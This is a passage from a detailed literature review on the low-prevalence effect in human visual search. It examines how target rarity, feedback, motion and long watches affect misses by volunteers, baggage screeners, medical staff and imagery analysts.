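A third possibility is that rare targets attract attention less strongly. Searchers hold a mental picture of the target and look first at things that resemble it. If their picture of a rare target is weaker, they will take longer to reach the target and may stop searching before they do. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes a version of this idea in which the picture of a seldom-seen target takes more mental effort to maintain, so the pictures of common targets guide the search more strongly.

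Hout and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, made the best-known case for a perceptual cause. Their four experiments used both ordinary search with eye tracking and rapid streams of images, and some targets were rarer than others. In the streams, people couldn't stop early and had little chance to press the wrong key out of habit, yet they still missed more of the rare targets. The eye movements suggested that people's attention was also drawn less readily to rare targets.

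The evidence on recognition is more consistent than the evidence on guidance. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual failures in the selection and identification of low-prevalence targets*, also mixed common and rare targets. They found that rarity mainly reduced people's ability to recognise a target they had looked at, and had less effect on whether they looked at it. Weak guidance is also hard to distinguish from early quitting, since both leave the target unseen. The distinction matters in practice because a longer search would fully correct early quitting but only partly make up for weak guidance.

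Eye tracking is only a rough guide to what a person examined, because people can dismiss an object without looking directly at it and can look at a spot while thinking about something else. The problem is worse in an X-ray of a packed bag, where a screener whose eyes rest on a gun may have been looking at the laptop on top of it.

### Remedies for early quitting

Slowing people down does not reliably help them find rare targets, even if they miss those targets because they stop searching too soon. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried this in a simulated baggage task by giving "speeding tickets" to people who answered too quickly. People took longer to say "no", but they found no more targets, and neither their criterion nor their sensitivity changed. Most likely, they stopped searching as early as before and then waited until they could answer without getting a ticket. Caruso and colleagues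 cite other work in which a forced delay did weaken the criterion shift. Still, a minimum viewing time only controls how long the image stays on the screen, and the searcher decides how much of that time to spend searching.

Another approach is to make each search smaller. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, showed people half the items first and the other half a second later. The halves occupied separate areas in some experiments and were intermixed in others. Neither arrangement improved the detection of rare targets, although someone who gives up after a few items might be expected to examine more of the picture if it arrives in portions.

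*An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance* (Peltier, 2017) covers attempts to improve searches for rare targets, including live feedback on people's eye movements, meant to show them which areas they haven't searched. Peltier judged that none of the attempts wholly succeeded, and the best of them raised false alarms as well as the hit rate.

These failures count against the view that most misses come from early quitting, but they don't refute it, because none of the methods guarantees that people inspect more items with the same care. A searcher who expects to find nothing may look at the remaining items without seriously considering them, which would turn search errors into identification errors and leave the miss rate unchanged.

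### Raising the stakes

The theory also predicts that a larger reward for finding a target should make people readier to say "yes", because it works like a higher penalty for missing one in the formula for the best criterion. Vidhya Navalpakkam and colleagues found in 2009 that a sufficient reward could restore the detection of rare targets in a simple search. Their later experiment, with more complex scenes, suggested that people combined value and prevalence in roughly the way that would earn them the most. But two other groups obtained contradictory results.

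Most of these experiments had a single kind of target, whereas at a checkpoint the rarest of several kinds tend to matter most. Hadjipanayi and colleagues created a similar conflict by having people search under a time limit for three possible targets, at most one of which was present in any display. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. The effect of prevalence shrank but remained, and prevalence influenced performance more than reward did overall.

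The study offered only small rewards. Each experiment had 36 online participants, who received £4 and earned points that served as entries in a lottery for £25. The cost ratio in the formula has to grow quickly to offset rarity, so it's unsurprising that a better chance at £25 offset only part of rarity's effect. A large enough bonus might do more. But paying only for finds also encourages false alarms, and searchers will settle on the right criterion only if the payments reflect how serious misses and false alarms really are.

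### Asking a different question

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. Some people searched as usual and said whether a target was present. Others used "similarity search": on every trial, they picked the item that looked most like a target, whether or not there was one. The researchers found strong low-prevalence effects under the usual instructions but detected none with similarity search, although the displays were identical and nobody had received any training.

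The two-threshold account offers a ready explanation. Someone who has to name the most target-like item can't give up and say "no", and never has to decide whether an item is target-like enough. The new instruction removes both of the decisions that prevalence is supposed to distort. The result also counts against the idea that people lose the ability to see rare targets, at least in displays of this kind. (Failing to detect an effect with about 40 people doesn't show that it is zero, but the contrast with the ordinary instructions is large.)

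It is less clear that similarity search would help at a checkpoint. Every bag contains one item that looks more like a gun than the rest, and that item is nearly always harmless. After picking it out, the screener still has to decide whether to open the bag. This is a yes-or-no decision about a rare event, so all the reasons for reluctance apply. Similarity search could still be worthwhile as a first step, because it gives people a reason to compare items across the whole image and so might reduce the number of targets they never look at. However, it would take time with every bag.

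### Using more people, or different ones

An organisation can reduce misses by using two searchers. Suppose each of two readers misses 30% of targets and has a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and the pair answers "yes" if either reader does. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 9% of targets, while the false alarm rate roughly doubles to 5.3%. This is better than asking one reader to be less strict, because a single reader who cut misses to 9% by shifting the criterion alone would have a false alarm rate of about 13%.

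That calculation assumes the two searchers' errors are independent, but two people who both expect to find nothing are likely to quit early on the same images and doubt the same faint shapes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that working in pairs did not improve the detection of rare targets in the 2007 baggage study. In a later laboratory experiment with mammograms, which Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe, pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. They also cite a variant in which each person searches for a different kind of target. This led to fewer misses than having one person search for everything, as one would expect if several mental pictures compete for attention. These arrangements add chances to catch what one person missed, but they require extra staff and do not make any individual less reluctant.

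The remaining option is to choose people who are good at the task. In one experiment with 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a follow-up with 141 students, who looked for a letter T among 23 similar shapes at 10% and 50% prevalence. They also took short tests of visual working memory, vigilance, control of attention and personality. The three mental abilities, introversion and the score in the 50% search together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets.

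Most of that predictive power came from the 50% search. Its correlation with the low-prevalence score was 0.67, which alone accounts for about 45% of the variation, and no other measure had a correlation above 0.3. This is convenient for employers, because a test with common targets takes minutes, whereas one with realistically rare targets would require thousands of trials. Peltier later applied the weights from the first experiment to new participants and more realistic images, and they still accounted for 42% of the variation.

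Students who searched longer before saying "no" tended to do better with rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). This fits the quitting threshold but contrasts with the speeding tickets, where extra time didn't help. People who take longer of their own accord are presumably still searching. But the test was a search for letters at 10% prevalence, with 27 targets per person, so we can't tell from it whether such a test would identify people who keep looking after months without a find.

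## Does feedback make the problem better or worse?

A screener who finds nothing for months usually doesn't learn whether all those "no" answers were right. In many laboratory experiments, volunteers find out after every trial. This feedback can reverse the effect of low prevalence on people's answers. When targets are rare, people who get feedback after every trial become more reluctant to report a target, while in some tasks people who get no feedback start to count more things as targets.

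### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, but this share gradually fell to 6%. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened when the share dropped all at once.

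Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change and found it in social and moral judgments too. People began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it, and when they were instructed and paid to resist it.

In signal detection terms, these people lowered their criterion when targets became rare, whereas searchers in most prevalence experiments raise theirs. One obvious difference is that a bag either contains a gun or doesn't, while the point at which purple becomes blue is a matter of opinion. Another is that Levari's participants judged one item at a time and didn't have to search. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that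 feedback was the main reason for the opposite results.

Sixty people did the dot task online, and the analysis used answers from 51 of them. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots of every shade blue when they got feedback, but called more dots blue when they didn't. Their d′ stayed about the same in both conditions.

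A second experiment, with 48 people, used invented shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter when the target shape became rare. Without feedback, people who had not yet done the feedback condition widened the category, while those who had done it kept their strict standard.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can observe about their own answers. Suppose an observer finds 90% of targets and has a false alarm rate of 10%. In 100 images with 50 targets, the observer says "yes" 50 times and makes five misses and five false alarms. In 100 images with ten targets, the observer says "yes" only 18 times and makes one miss and nine false alarms. Without feedback, the observer can notice only that they now say "yes" less often, and may think they have become too strict. With feedback, the observer notices that nearly all the errors are false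 alarms and has a reason to become stricter. The observer would have to miss about 26% of the targets to make the two kinds of error equally frequent again.

Feedback doesn't seem to make people better at seeing. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced their bias but didn't change their sensitivity. When targets are rare, though, a strict criterion for reporting a target produces the fewest errors, so feedback that steers people towards it leads to more misses.

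In Lyu and colleagues' study, people who received feedback when targets were rare sometimes answered "no" even to the bluest dots. This doesn't fit a simple change in how blue a dot had to be for people to answer "yes". They also answered slightly faster, so haste may account for some of these misses. For a search organisation, missing obvious targets is more worrying than disagreements over borderline cases.

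### Skin marks, blood cells and road hazards

In more realistic tasks, removing feedback usually stops people from becoming more reluctant to report targets as they get rarer, but it seldom makes people clearly more lenient. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 phone app users, who judged whether pictures showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up either half or a fifth of the 80 pictures in each block. With feedback, people were more reluctant to answer "melanoma" when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, the average criterion, c, was 0.34 when half the pictures showed melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

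The effect of feedback also carried over into the next block. People were more reluctant to report a target after a low-prevalence block with feedback, and less reluctant after a high-prevalence block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't fade measurably as the gap between blocks grew. Wolfe suggests that target prevalence during training might therefore affect staff's criterion long after training ends. This extrapolates well beyond his data, since only 16% of the pairs of blocks were a day or more apart and both blocks used the same task.

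Blood cells provide a test with professionals. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists, to pick out blast cells. These are abnormal white blood cells whose presence is often a sign of leukaemia. Prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, once with feedback and once without, and nobody announced the change. The paper's regression model implies these average criteria:

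| | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Novices, without feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Professionals, with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Professionals, without feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when the cells became rarer, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed detectably. However, the professionals were no less reluctant without feedback than with it, and at 20% prevalence their c, the measure of this reluctance, was higher without it. Some of this is carry-over from people who did the feedback condition first, but the nine professionals who started without feedback already had a c of 0.37 at 50% prevalence, compared with 0.04 for novices who started the same way. Lyu and colleagues think the professionals may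 have learned from their work to expect disease to be rare.

Knowing that targets are rare can be enough to make people reluctant to report them. In an earlier experiment with blast cells, Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence before each block and gave them no feedback. Low prevalence still raised the criterion. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers and the radiologists in the mammography study had no immediate feedback either, but they knew that targets were rare and missed more of them.

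Results from other tasks vary. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, studied people watching videos of road scenes. According to Caruso and colleagues, rare hazards made these viewers more reluctant to report a hazard only when they received feedback. Without feedback, they were comparatively lenient, but not enough to count as concept change. Results are also mixed for face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Lyu and colleagues report a shift towards leniency in one experiment without feedback, a small shift in another and none in a third.

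In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) describes a search for a letter T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox interprets this as concept change. However, if people had become more willing to report a target, they should also have missed fewer, so the extra false alarms could mean that they became less accurate.

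### Feedback in the pooled evidence

Caruso and colleagues tested in a meta-analysis whether feedback enlarges the criterion shift. Of their 62 comparisons, 22 came from experiments with feedback after every trial and 34 from experiments with none. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback (b = −0.97, p = .034). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The paper also reports 24 such tests, and about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if there were no real effects. However, this test addressed the main hypothesis, and experiments that switched feedback on and off also found a larger shift with feedback.

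The other six comparisons came from experiments that gave people a summary of their performance after each block. For these, the meta-analysis detected no effect on the criterion (b = 0.14, p = .454). Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback may have to be immediate to make people more reluctant to report a target. But all six comparisons come from one publication, and the confidence interval includes moderate effects in either direction.

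In the pooled data, the low-prevalence effect persisted without feedback. If every comparison counted equally, the overall average shift of −1.80 would split into roughly −2.4 with feedback and −1.5 without it. A shift of −1.5 is still very large, which is hard to reconcile with the skin and blood-cell studies, where the shift disappeared. Perhaps participants in many search experiments know from the instructions that targets will be rare. When targets are unmistakable, participants may also be able to infer that there are few of them, because they can be confident in each "no". Cox's letter search doesn't fit this second explanation well, since a T is about as unmistakable as a target can be.

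### Telling people that they miss too much

If people raise their criterion because nearly all the errors they hear about are false alarms, then hearing about more misses should lower it. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues tested this in a search for letters. They gave mostly accurate feedback, but on 20% of the trials without a target, they falsely told participants that they had missed one. If targets really appeared on 2% of trials, these false reports would make them seem to appear on more than 20%. Participants missed fewer real targets than people who received no false feedback, but made more false alarms. They also won points for correct answers and lost them for errors, so the false feedback might have worked less well without this scoring.

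Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, removed the points. They gave 60 people without medical training 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added by computer. Four times during the session, two of the three groups read that most people miss 20% of cancers. Regardless of their actual performance, people in one of these groups were told they were missing about 40%, and people in the other about 17%. The third group received no feedback.

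The people who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback (by 1.6 standard deviations) but made more false alarms (by 1.3). Their sensitivity did not change detectably, but they took longer to answer "no", which suggests that they searched more thoroughly as well as lowering their criterion for answering "yes". Praise had no detectable effect.

The participants' own ratings don't support Kunar and colleagues' view that this is an effect of motivation. Those who read that they were doing badly reported the least effort and motivation of the three groups, although they found the most cancers. A simpler explanation is that they believed they were missing cancers and answered "yes" more readily.

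In a second experiment, the feedback criticised both kinds of error, to avoid the extra false alarms. Twenty people read that they were missing twice as many cancers as most people and raising false alarms about three times as often. They still made more false alarms than a group without feedback, and this time they didn't miss significantly fewer cancers. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate reduction in misses, but it found no evidence that false feedback can reduce both kinds of error at once.

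In a workplace, false feedback would mean deceiving staff about how well they do their jobs, and in a clinic it would mean telling doctors about cancers that did not exist. Schwark and colleagues acknowledged this ethical problem. The practical problem, as Lyu and colleagues point out, is that people stop trusting information once they know it is unreliable. Kunar's participants had only one session in which to become suspicious, and the researchers didn't check whether they believed the messages. Employees would have years to become suspicious and could compare scores with colleagues.

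An honest message might achieve some of the same benefit. In another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, 20 people read a passage about the harm that missed and mistaken diagnoses cause, while 20 others read a neutral description of breast screening. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. The participants were students and other volunteers, though, and radiologists already know that cancer is dangerous, so the passage might help them less. Another option is to give staff true feedback on inserted images with known answers, as airports do with fictitious threats.

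### Searching without learning the answer

Imagery analysts seldom learn what they missed. Laboratory figures from studies with full feedback may therefore overstate how much more reluctant analysts become to report a target when targets get rarer, as Caruso and colleagues warn for applied search in general. Analysts could still be very reluctant, because they know that most footage shows nothing of interest, and they may be slow to adjust when that changes. In the blood-cell study, people who had just finished a low-prevalence block with feedback then did a block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts. They stayed reluctant to call a cell a blast throughout the block's 120 images. An analyst who moves from a quiet area to a busy one might do the same.

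Most real jobs provide some feedback, but more about false alarms than about misses. Wolfe gives the example of an airport, where opening a suspect bag reveals a false alarm but a missed weapon usually produces no feedback. An analyst who reports a suspicious vehicle may later hear that it was a delivery van, but will probably never hear about the vehicle that nobody reported. People who learn only about their false alarms have good reason to become stricter about what they report, perhaps even more than people who receive full feedback. This is a prediction, since the experiments above gave feedback on every trial, after a block or not at all.

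Concept change is more likely when the target is vague. An analyst looking for a particular type of missile launcher has a fairly fixed standard. An analyst on a pattern-of-life mission has to decide what counts as a departure from routine, which is more like judging whether a proposal is unethical. After uneventful weeks, that analyst might begin to report ordinary traffic as suspicious, and Levari's results suggest that warning the analyst would not prevent this. Some of those reports might catch real targets that a stricter analyst would dismiss, but others would use up time and aircraft on harmless events. Counts of suspicious activity from quiet and busy areas would also no longer be comparable.

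Counting more things as suspicious would not keep an analyst from ending a search too early. Levari's participants did not have to search, because they judged a single dot in the middle of the screen, whereas an analyst has to find a truck before deciding whether it is suspicious.

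## Does the effect hold for moving imagery and long watches?

In most of the experiments so far, a still image stayed on the screen until the searcher answered. Someone watching surveillance video has less control over the timing. A truck that stops at a house for a minute drives away whether or not the analyst has noticed it, and a live feed continues even after the analyst decides there is no target. Early quitting seems to explain part of the low-prevalence effect in still images, so the effect might be weaker when the searcher can't end the search early.

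### Road hazards in a third of a second

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested drivers with 333-millisecond clips from dashboard cameras. Some clips showed a hazard that called for an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal in the road. Each clip ended on its own, so drivers could not save time by stopping a search early. Sixteen people judged 440 clips on one day, when half the clips showed a hazard, and 500 on another day, when 4% did. They were told after every clip whether they had been right.

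Observers missed 18% of the hazards at 50% prevalence and 40% at 4%. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and their criterion (c) rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while their sensitivity (d′) did not change detectably. A stricter criterion can therefore produce a large prevalence effect in natural moving scenes, even when observers have no chance to stop early. In a further experiment with 32 people, the miss rate rose from 37% at 10% prevalence to 57% at 1%. Each person saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, but the group saw 160 in total. Half of the participants first read a warning that observers often miss rare events, but it had no detectable benefit.

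Other groups of 16 did the task with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18% | 40% |
| After every clip, with a chance to correct the answer first | 18% | 34% |
| After misses only | 16% | 26% |
| None after individual clips | 24% | 27% |

The last row comes closest to surveillance work. Its three-point difference could easily be due to chance, although with only 16 people, a true rise of up to about ten points would also fit the data. Feedback only on misses is the reverse of what most jobs provide, and people who received it still missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

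These clips are moving images, but viewing them is not much like keeping a long watch, because the observers knew exactly when to look and had to answer each time.

### Searching among moving objects

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, replaced separate trials with a continuous stream. Twenty-four letter-like shapes drifted across the screen in straight lines. Each took about six seconds to cross, and a new one entered every quarter of a second as another left. People watched for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the target. The target was a T for some people and an L for others, and the other shapes were halfway between the two letters. The researchers divided the stream into six-second windows, whose boundaries viewers could not see, and showed a target in either 10% or 40% of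 them. A comparison group searched still displays that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. Nobody received feedback on accuracy.

The analysis covered 193 people. In a second experiment, 115 people all looked for both letters, one present 40% of the time and the other 10%.

Peltier, Guillory and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 60 people in *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli in a Visual Search*, with sonar and security monitoring in mind. Their shapes moved in random directions and bounced off one another. Each display lasted seven seconds, and people pressed a key only if they saw a T, which was present in 50% or 10% of displays. The table gives the share of targets people found in the three experiments. Most of the figures for Becker and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

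| | Still, commoner target | Still, rarer target | Moving, commoner target | Moving, rarer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltier and colleagues, 50% and 10% | 57% | 48% | 37% | 25% |
| Becker and colleagues, one target, 40% and 10% | 54% | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| Becker and colleagues, two targets, 40% and 10% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 33% |

People missed a larger share of targets when the shapes moved and when targets were rare, and they missed the most when both were true. None of the three experiments detected an interaction, so rarity did not clearly increase misses more with moving shapes than with still ones.

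Becker and colleagues conclude that the effect is of similar size in both kinds of search. Their data support this only loosely, because the effect was small. By a rough calculation from the published test for their first experiment, the effect with moving shapes could be anywhere from seven percentage points smaller to ten points larger. The lack of feedback may be one reason rarity raised the miss rate by only four to six points. That would fit the road-hazard results, where people without feedback missed hazards only slightly more often when they were rare.

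Some of the hits in Peltier and colleagues' experiment were probably guesses. With moving shapes, the false alarm rate was 21% when targets were common and 12% when they were rare. If people who had found nothing guessed "target" equally often whether or not one was there, they actually found only about 20% of the common targets and 15% of the rare ones. Most of the 12-point gap in hits would then be due to people guessing less often when targets were rare. The results for still displays are harder to interpret, because false alarms rose from 2% to 12% as targets became rare, whereas a stricter criterion would have lowered them. Each of these groups had only 16 to 18 people, so a few careless participants could account for the rise.

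The two studies also differ on how motion affects sensitivity. Peltier and colleagues' volunteers had a d′ of about 2 with still shapes and 0.7 with moving ones. Becker and colleagues' volunteers also found fewer targets when the shapes moved, but their false alarm rate was only 1.6% with moving shapes, compared with 18.7% with still ones. Their averages give a d′ of 0.9 for still shapes and 1.9 for moving ones, with c rising from 0.4 to 1.2. By these measures, people watching moving shapes were better at telling targets from other shapes and much more reluctant to respond. However, the false alarm rate for a continuous stream depends on how the researchers divide the stream. Shapes that drift in straight lines may also be easier to check than shapes that bounce about.

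Peltier and colleagues then tested whether adding a common target would help people find the rare one. Another eighteen people searched moving displays for a T, present 10% of the time, and an L, present 40% of the time. They found 44% of the Ts, compared with 25% for people who searched only for the T. But their false alarm rate was 31% instead of 12%, and their sensitivity (d′) was no better. People pressed the same key for either letter, so anyone who mistook a non-target shape for an L scored a hit if the display happened to contain a T.

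### If people can't quit, why do they miss more?

Becker and colleagues recorded where each target was when people reported it. People found targets across most of the screen in still displays, but in moving displays the targets they found clustered just above the centre and slightly to the left, as if people had kept their eyes in one place and checked whatever drifted past. If analysts watch video in the same way, targets that stay in the lower part of the picture will be easier to miss.

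To explain the extra misses, Becker and colleagues adapt an older model of search in which every item in view has a level of activation. The more conspicuous an item is and the more it resembles the target, the higher its activation. People look closely only at items whose activation exceeds a threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, fewer items get a close look. In a still picture, the searcher runs out of items to examine sooner and answers "no". In a moving one, more items drift past unexamined. The same change would therefore cause misses in both tasks, and early quitting would be only a by-product.

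The title of the paper presents this account as established, but neither experiment measured which items people examined. A stricter criterion for each item would also explain the results, and in the road clips a change of criterion was enough to explain them. Becker and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because about three-quarters of the misses in Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking study were targets that people had never looked at. However, that figure comes from still displays and includes misses unrelated to rarity. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that people can quit a continuous task in a looser sense, by looking away from the screen or pausing their search.

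The second experiment is stronger evidence than the first against early quitting as the explanation. Half of the displays contained a target of some kind, so people had no general reason to give up sooner, yet they still missed the rarer letter more often.

### Watching for events

A surveillance target is often an event rather than a particular kind of object. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, used lifeguards as their example. In their task, 8 to 20 grey discs kept fading and returning, and people had to report any disc that stayed faint longer than usual. The probability of such an event was 25% for one group and 75% for another. The conference abstract reports a low-prevalence effect but gives no miss rates, and a 25% chance is far from rare.

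Paavola and Moore also borrowed an idea from lifeguard practice. A red circle flashed occasionally, and half of the participants had to report it in addition to the targets. These participants did not find more of the rare targets. Their detection rates for common and rare targets were closer only because they missed more of the common ones. The red circle looked nothing like the real target, so people could report it without checking whether any disc was faint.

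Evidence from similar tasks is mixed. Becker and colleagues describe two studies in which people watched for a target colour among stationary items that slowly changed colour. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found no such effect in 2018, but they suspected that items had spent too little time in the target colour in both conditions.

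The study that most resembles a security control room comes from Judith Gelernter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), 108 people spent half an hour learning to recognise threats, then two hours watching a screen divided into four. Views of ten places inside a building rotated through the four quarters, each shown for a minute at a time. Counting and sorting the hats worn by people in the video took most of the participants' attention, but they also had to click the mouse to call the police if they saw a threat. Carnegie Mellon University reports that participants were randomly split into three groups of 36, which saw two, nine or 25 threats, and that the US Army Research Laboratory helped fund the study.

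People who saw two threats missed about 45% of them, and people who saw 25 missed about 25%. The university's account gives no result for people who saw nine. Most of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife. If every one-minute view counts as a clip, the two-hour session contained 480 clips, so prevalence was 0.4% for the group that saw two threats and 5% for the group that saw 25.

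The 45% represents about 32 misses out of 72 opportunities, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But each person had only two events to notice, and if those two happened to be hard to spot, the miss rate would be high however people searched. The account also omits false alarms, so we can't tell whether the people shown 25 threats were better at noticing them or just readier to click. All three groups counted hats, so the counting alone can't explain the difference between them. But it probably raised the number of misses, and an analyst with nothing else to do might notice more.

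Gelernter's result may also combine the effects of rarity and time spent watching. A person who sees two threats in two hours may have watched uneventful video for an hour or more before one appears.

### Rare targets late in a watch

Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. It is distinct from the low-prevalence effect, but both may affect someone who looks for rare targets through a long shift.

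In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of grey images that usually lasted 0.8 seconds and responded to targets, which lasted 1.2 seconds. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images. Detection declined over time, with sensitivity (d′) falling and the response criterion (c) rising, and the decline persisted across these modest differences in prevalence. Sensitivity was somewhat higher when targets were more frequent, unlike in most search experiments.

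Even if time has the same effect on d′ and c at every prevalence, it can cause more misses when targets are rare. Take an observer with a d′ of 2.5, whose c is 0 for common targets and 0.9 for rare ones. Suppose that half an hour of watching lowers d′ to 2.0 and raises c by 0.2. (The direction of these changes follows Skinner and colleagues, but the sizes are invented.)

| | Common targets missed | Rare targets missed |
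|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 11% | 36% |
| Half an hour later | 21% | 54% |

The same change in the observer raises the miss rate by about ten percentage points for common targets and 18 for rare ones. The increase is larger for rare targets because their stricter criterion puts the cutoff near the peak of the bell curve for targets, where a small shift affects many more of them.

Baggage screening shows less sign of a decline over time. European rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested whether performance falls after that. As detailed in Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, 71 professional screeners inspected simulated X-ray images for 60 minutes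 on two occasions, three to five weeks apart. One in eight bags held a gun, knife or bomb on one occasion and one in two on the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the rest worked straight through.

The screeners had a lower hit rate and a lower false alarm rate when threats were rarer, but their performance did not decline over the hour. Breaks made no detectable difference to performance, although people who worked without them reported more distress. From the first 20 minutes to the second, the screeners' criterion for reporting a threat became stricter when threats were rare and looser when threats were common, then stayed steady.

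The screeners knew the prevalence beforehand, but their criterion settled only after they had experienced it. So when people in an experiment become more reluctant to respond during the first half hour, they may be losing concentration or learning how rare the targets are. Staff who have done the same job for years presumably already know how rare targets are, so learning would be a poor explanation for a decline within their ordinary shifts.

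The experiment also provides evidence that d′ can mislead when the two bell curves have different widths. Screeners' d′ was higher when threats were rare, although there is no obvious reason why rarity would improve their eyesight. Buser and her co-authors estimated that the curve for bags with threats was about one and a half times as wide as the curve for harmless bags. Using d<sub>a</sub>, a measure that allows for this difference, keeps a change in screeners' reluctance to report a threat from looking like a change in skill. The same problem may explain why Kosovicheva and colleagues found slightly higher d′ values for rare hazards in two of their experiments.

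CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Zurich organisation that ran the study, notes that the screeners knew they were being tested, which may have kept them alert, and that they all came from one airport. Good performance for one hour also doesn't show that people could repeat it several times a day for months.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed screeners at work for 18 weeks. Twenty-two of them could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time. Fictitious threats inserted by the screening system made up about 2% of their images. Their hit rate for these threats stayed stable over a session when they worked at a low or average pace, but fell when they worked at a high pace. As sessions went on, screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. But screeners could stop early if they felt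 tired, so those still working late in the hour were probably the ones who felt fresh.

An earlier field study, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found a similar decline. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, they found 94% of inserted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their miss rate roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%.

In baggage screening, each image stays available until the screener makes a decision about it. In a typical vigilance task, a moment's distraction is enough to miss the signal. Hollock describes two jobs: reading still images one at a time, which resembles baggage screening, and watching near-live drone video, which is closer to a vigilance task. The reassuring airport results may therefore apply to reading still images but not to watching video.

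### Studies of imagery analysts

At least one search experiment has tested working analysts. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, by Matzen, Haass and colleagues, compared eight professional analysts of synthetic aperture radar images, eight people who knew the images well from other work (mostly radar engineers) and eight novices. These images look like photographs but take long training to interpret. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, with one image showing a scene and the other showing what had changed there. Half of the pairs contained a target of the kind the analysts looked for in their daily work, and people had up to 45 seconds to decide.

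| | Correct answers | Average time to answer | Average time to first look at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74% | 9.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Experienced non-analysts | 70% | 14.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Novices | 57% | 22.4 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

The analysts were clearly faster than the other two groups and more accurate than the novices. Their small lead in accuracy over the experienced non-analysts could be due to chance. The analysts were also faster than the novices, with about the same accuracy, when searching for a letter T among similar shapes, so their speed was not limited to radar images.

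Half of the pairs contained a target, so the experiment can't show how the analysts would search when targets are rare. The overall accuracy figures also don't separate misses from false alarms. The analysts may have learned to quit early because they found targets quickly, and quitting early would matter more on a quiet mission than in this test.

None of the studies described so far tested serving ISR analysts at different target prevalences. The professionals whom researchers have tested this way are mainly baggage screeners, radiologists and medical technologists, and all of them judged still images.

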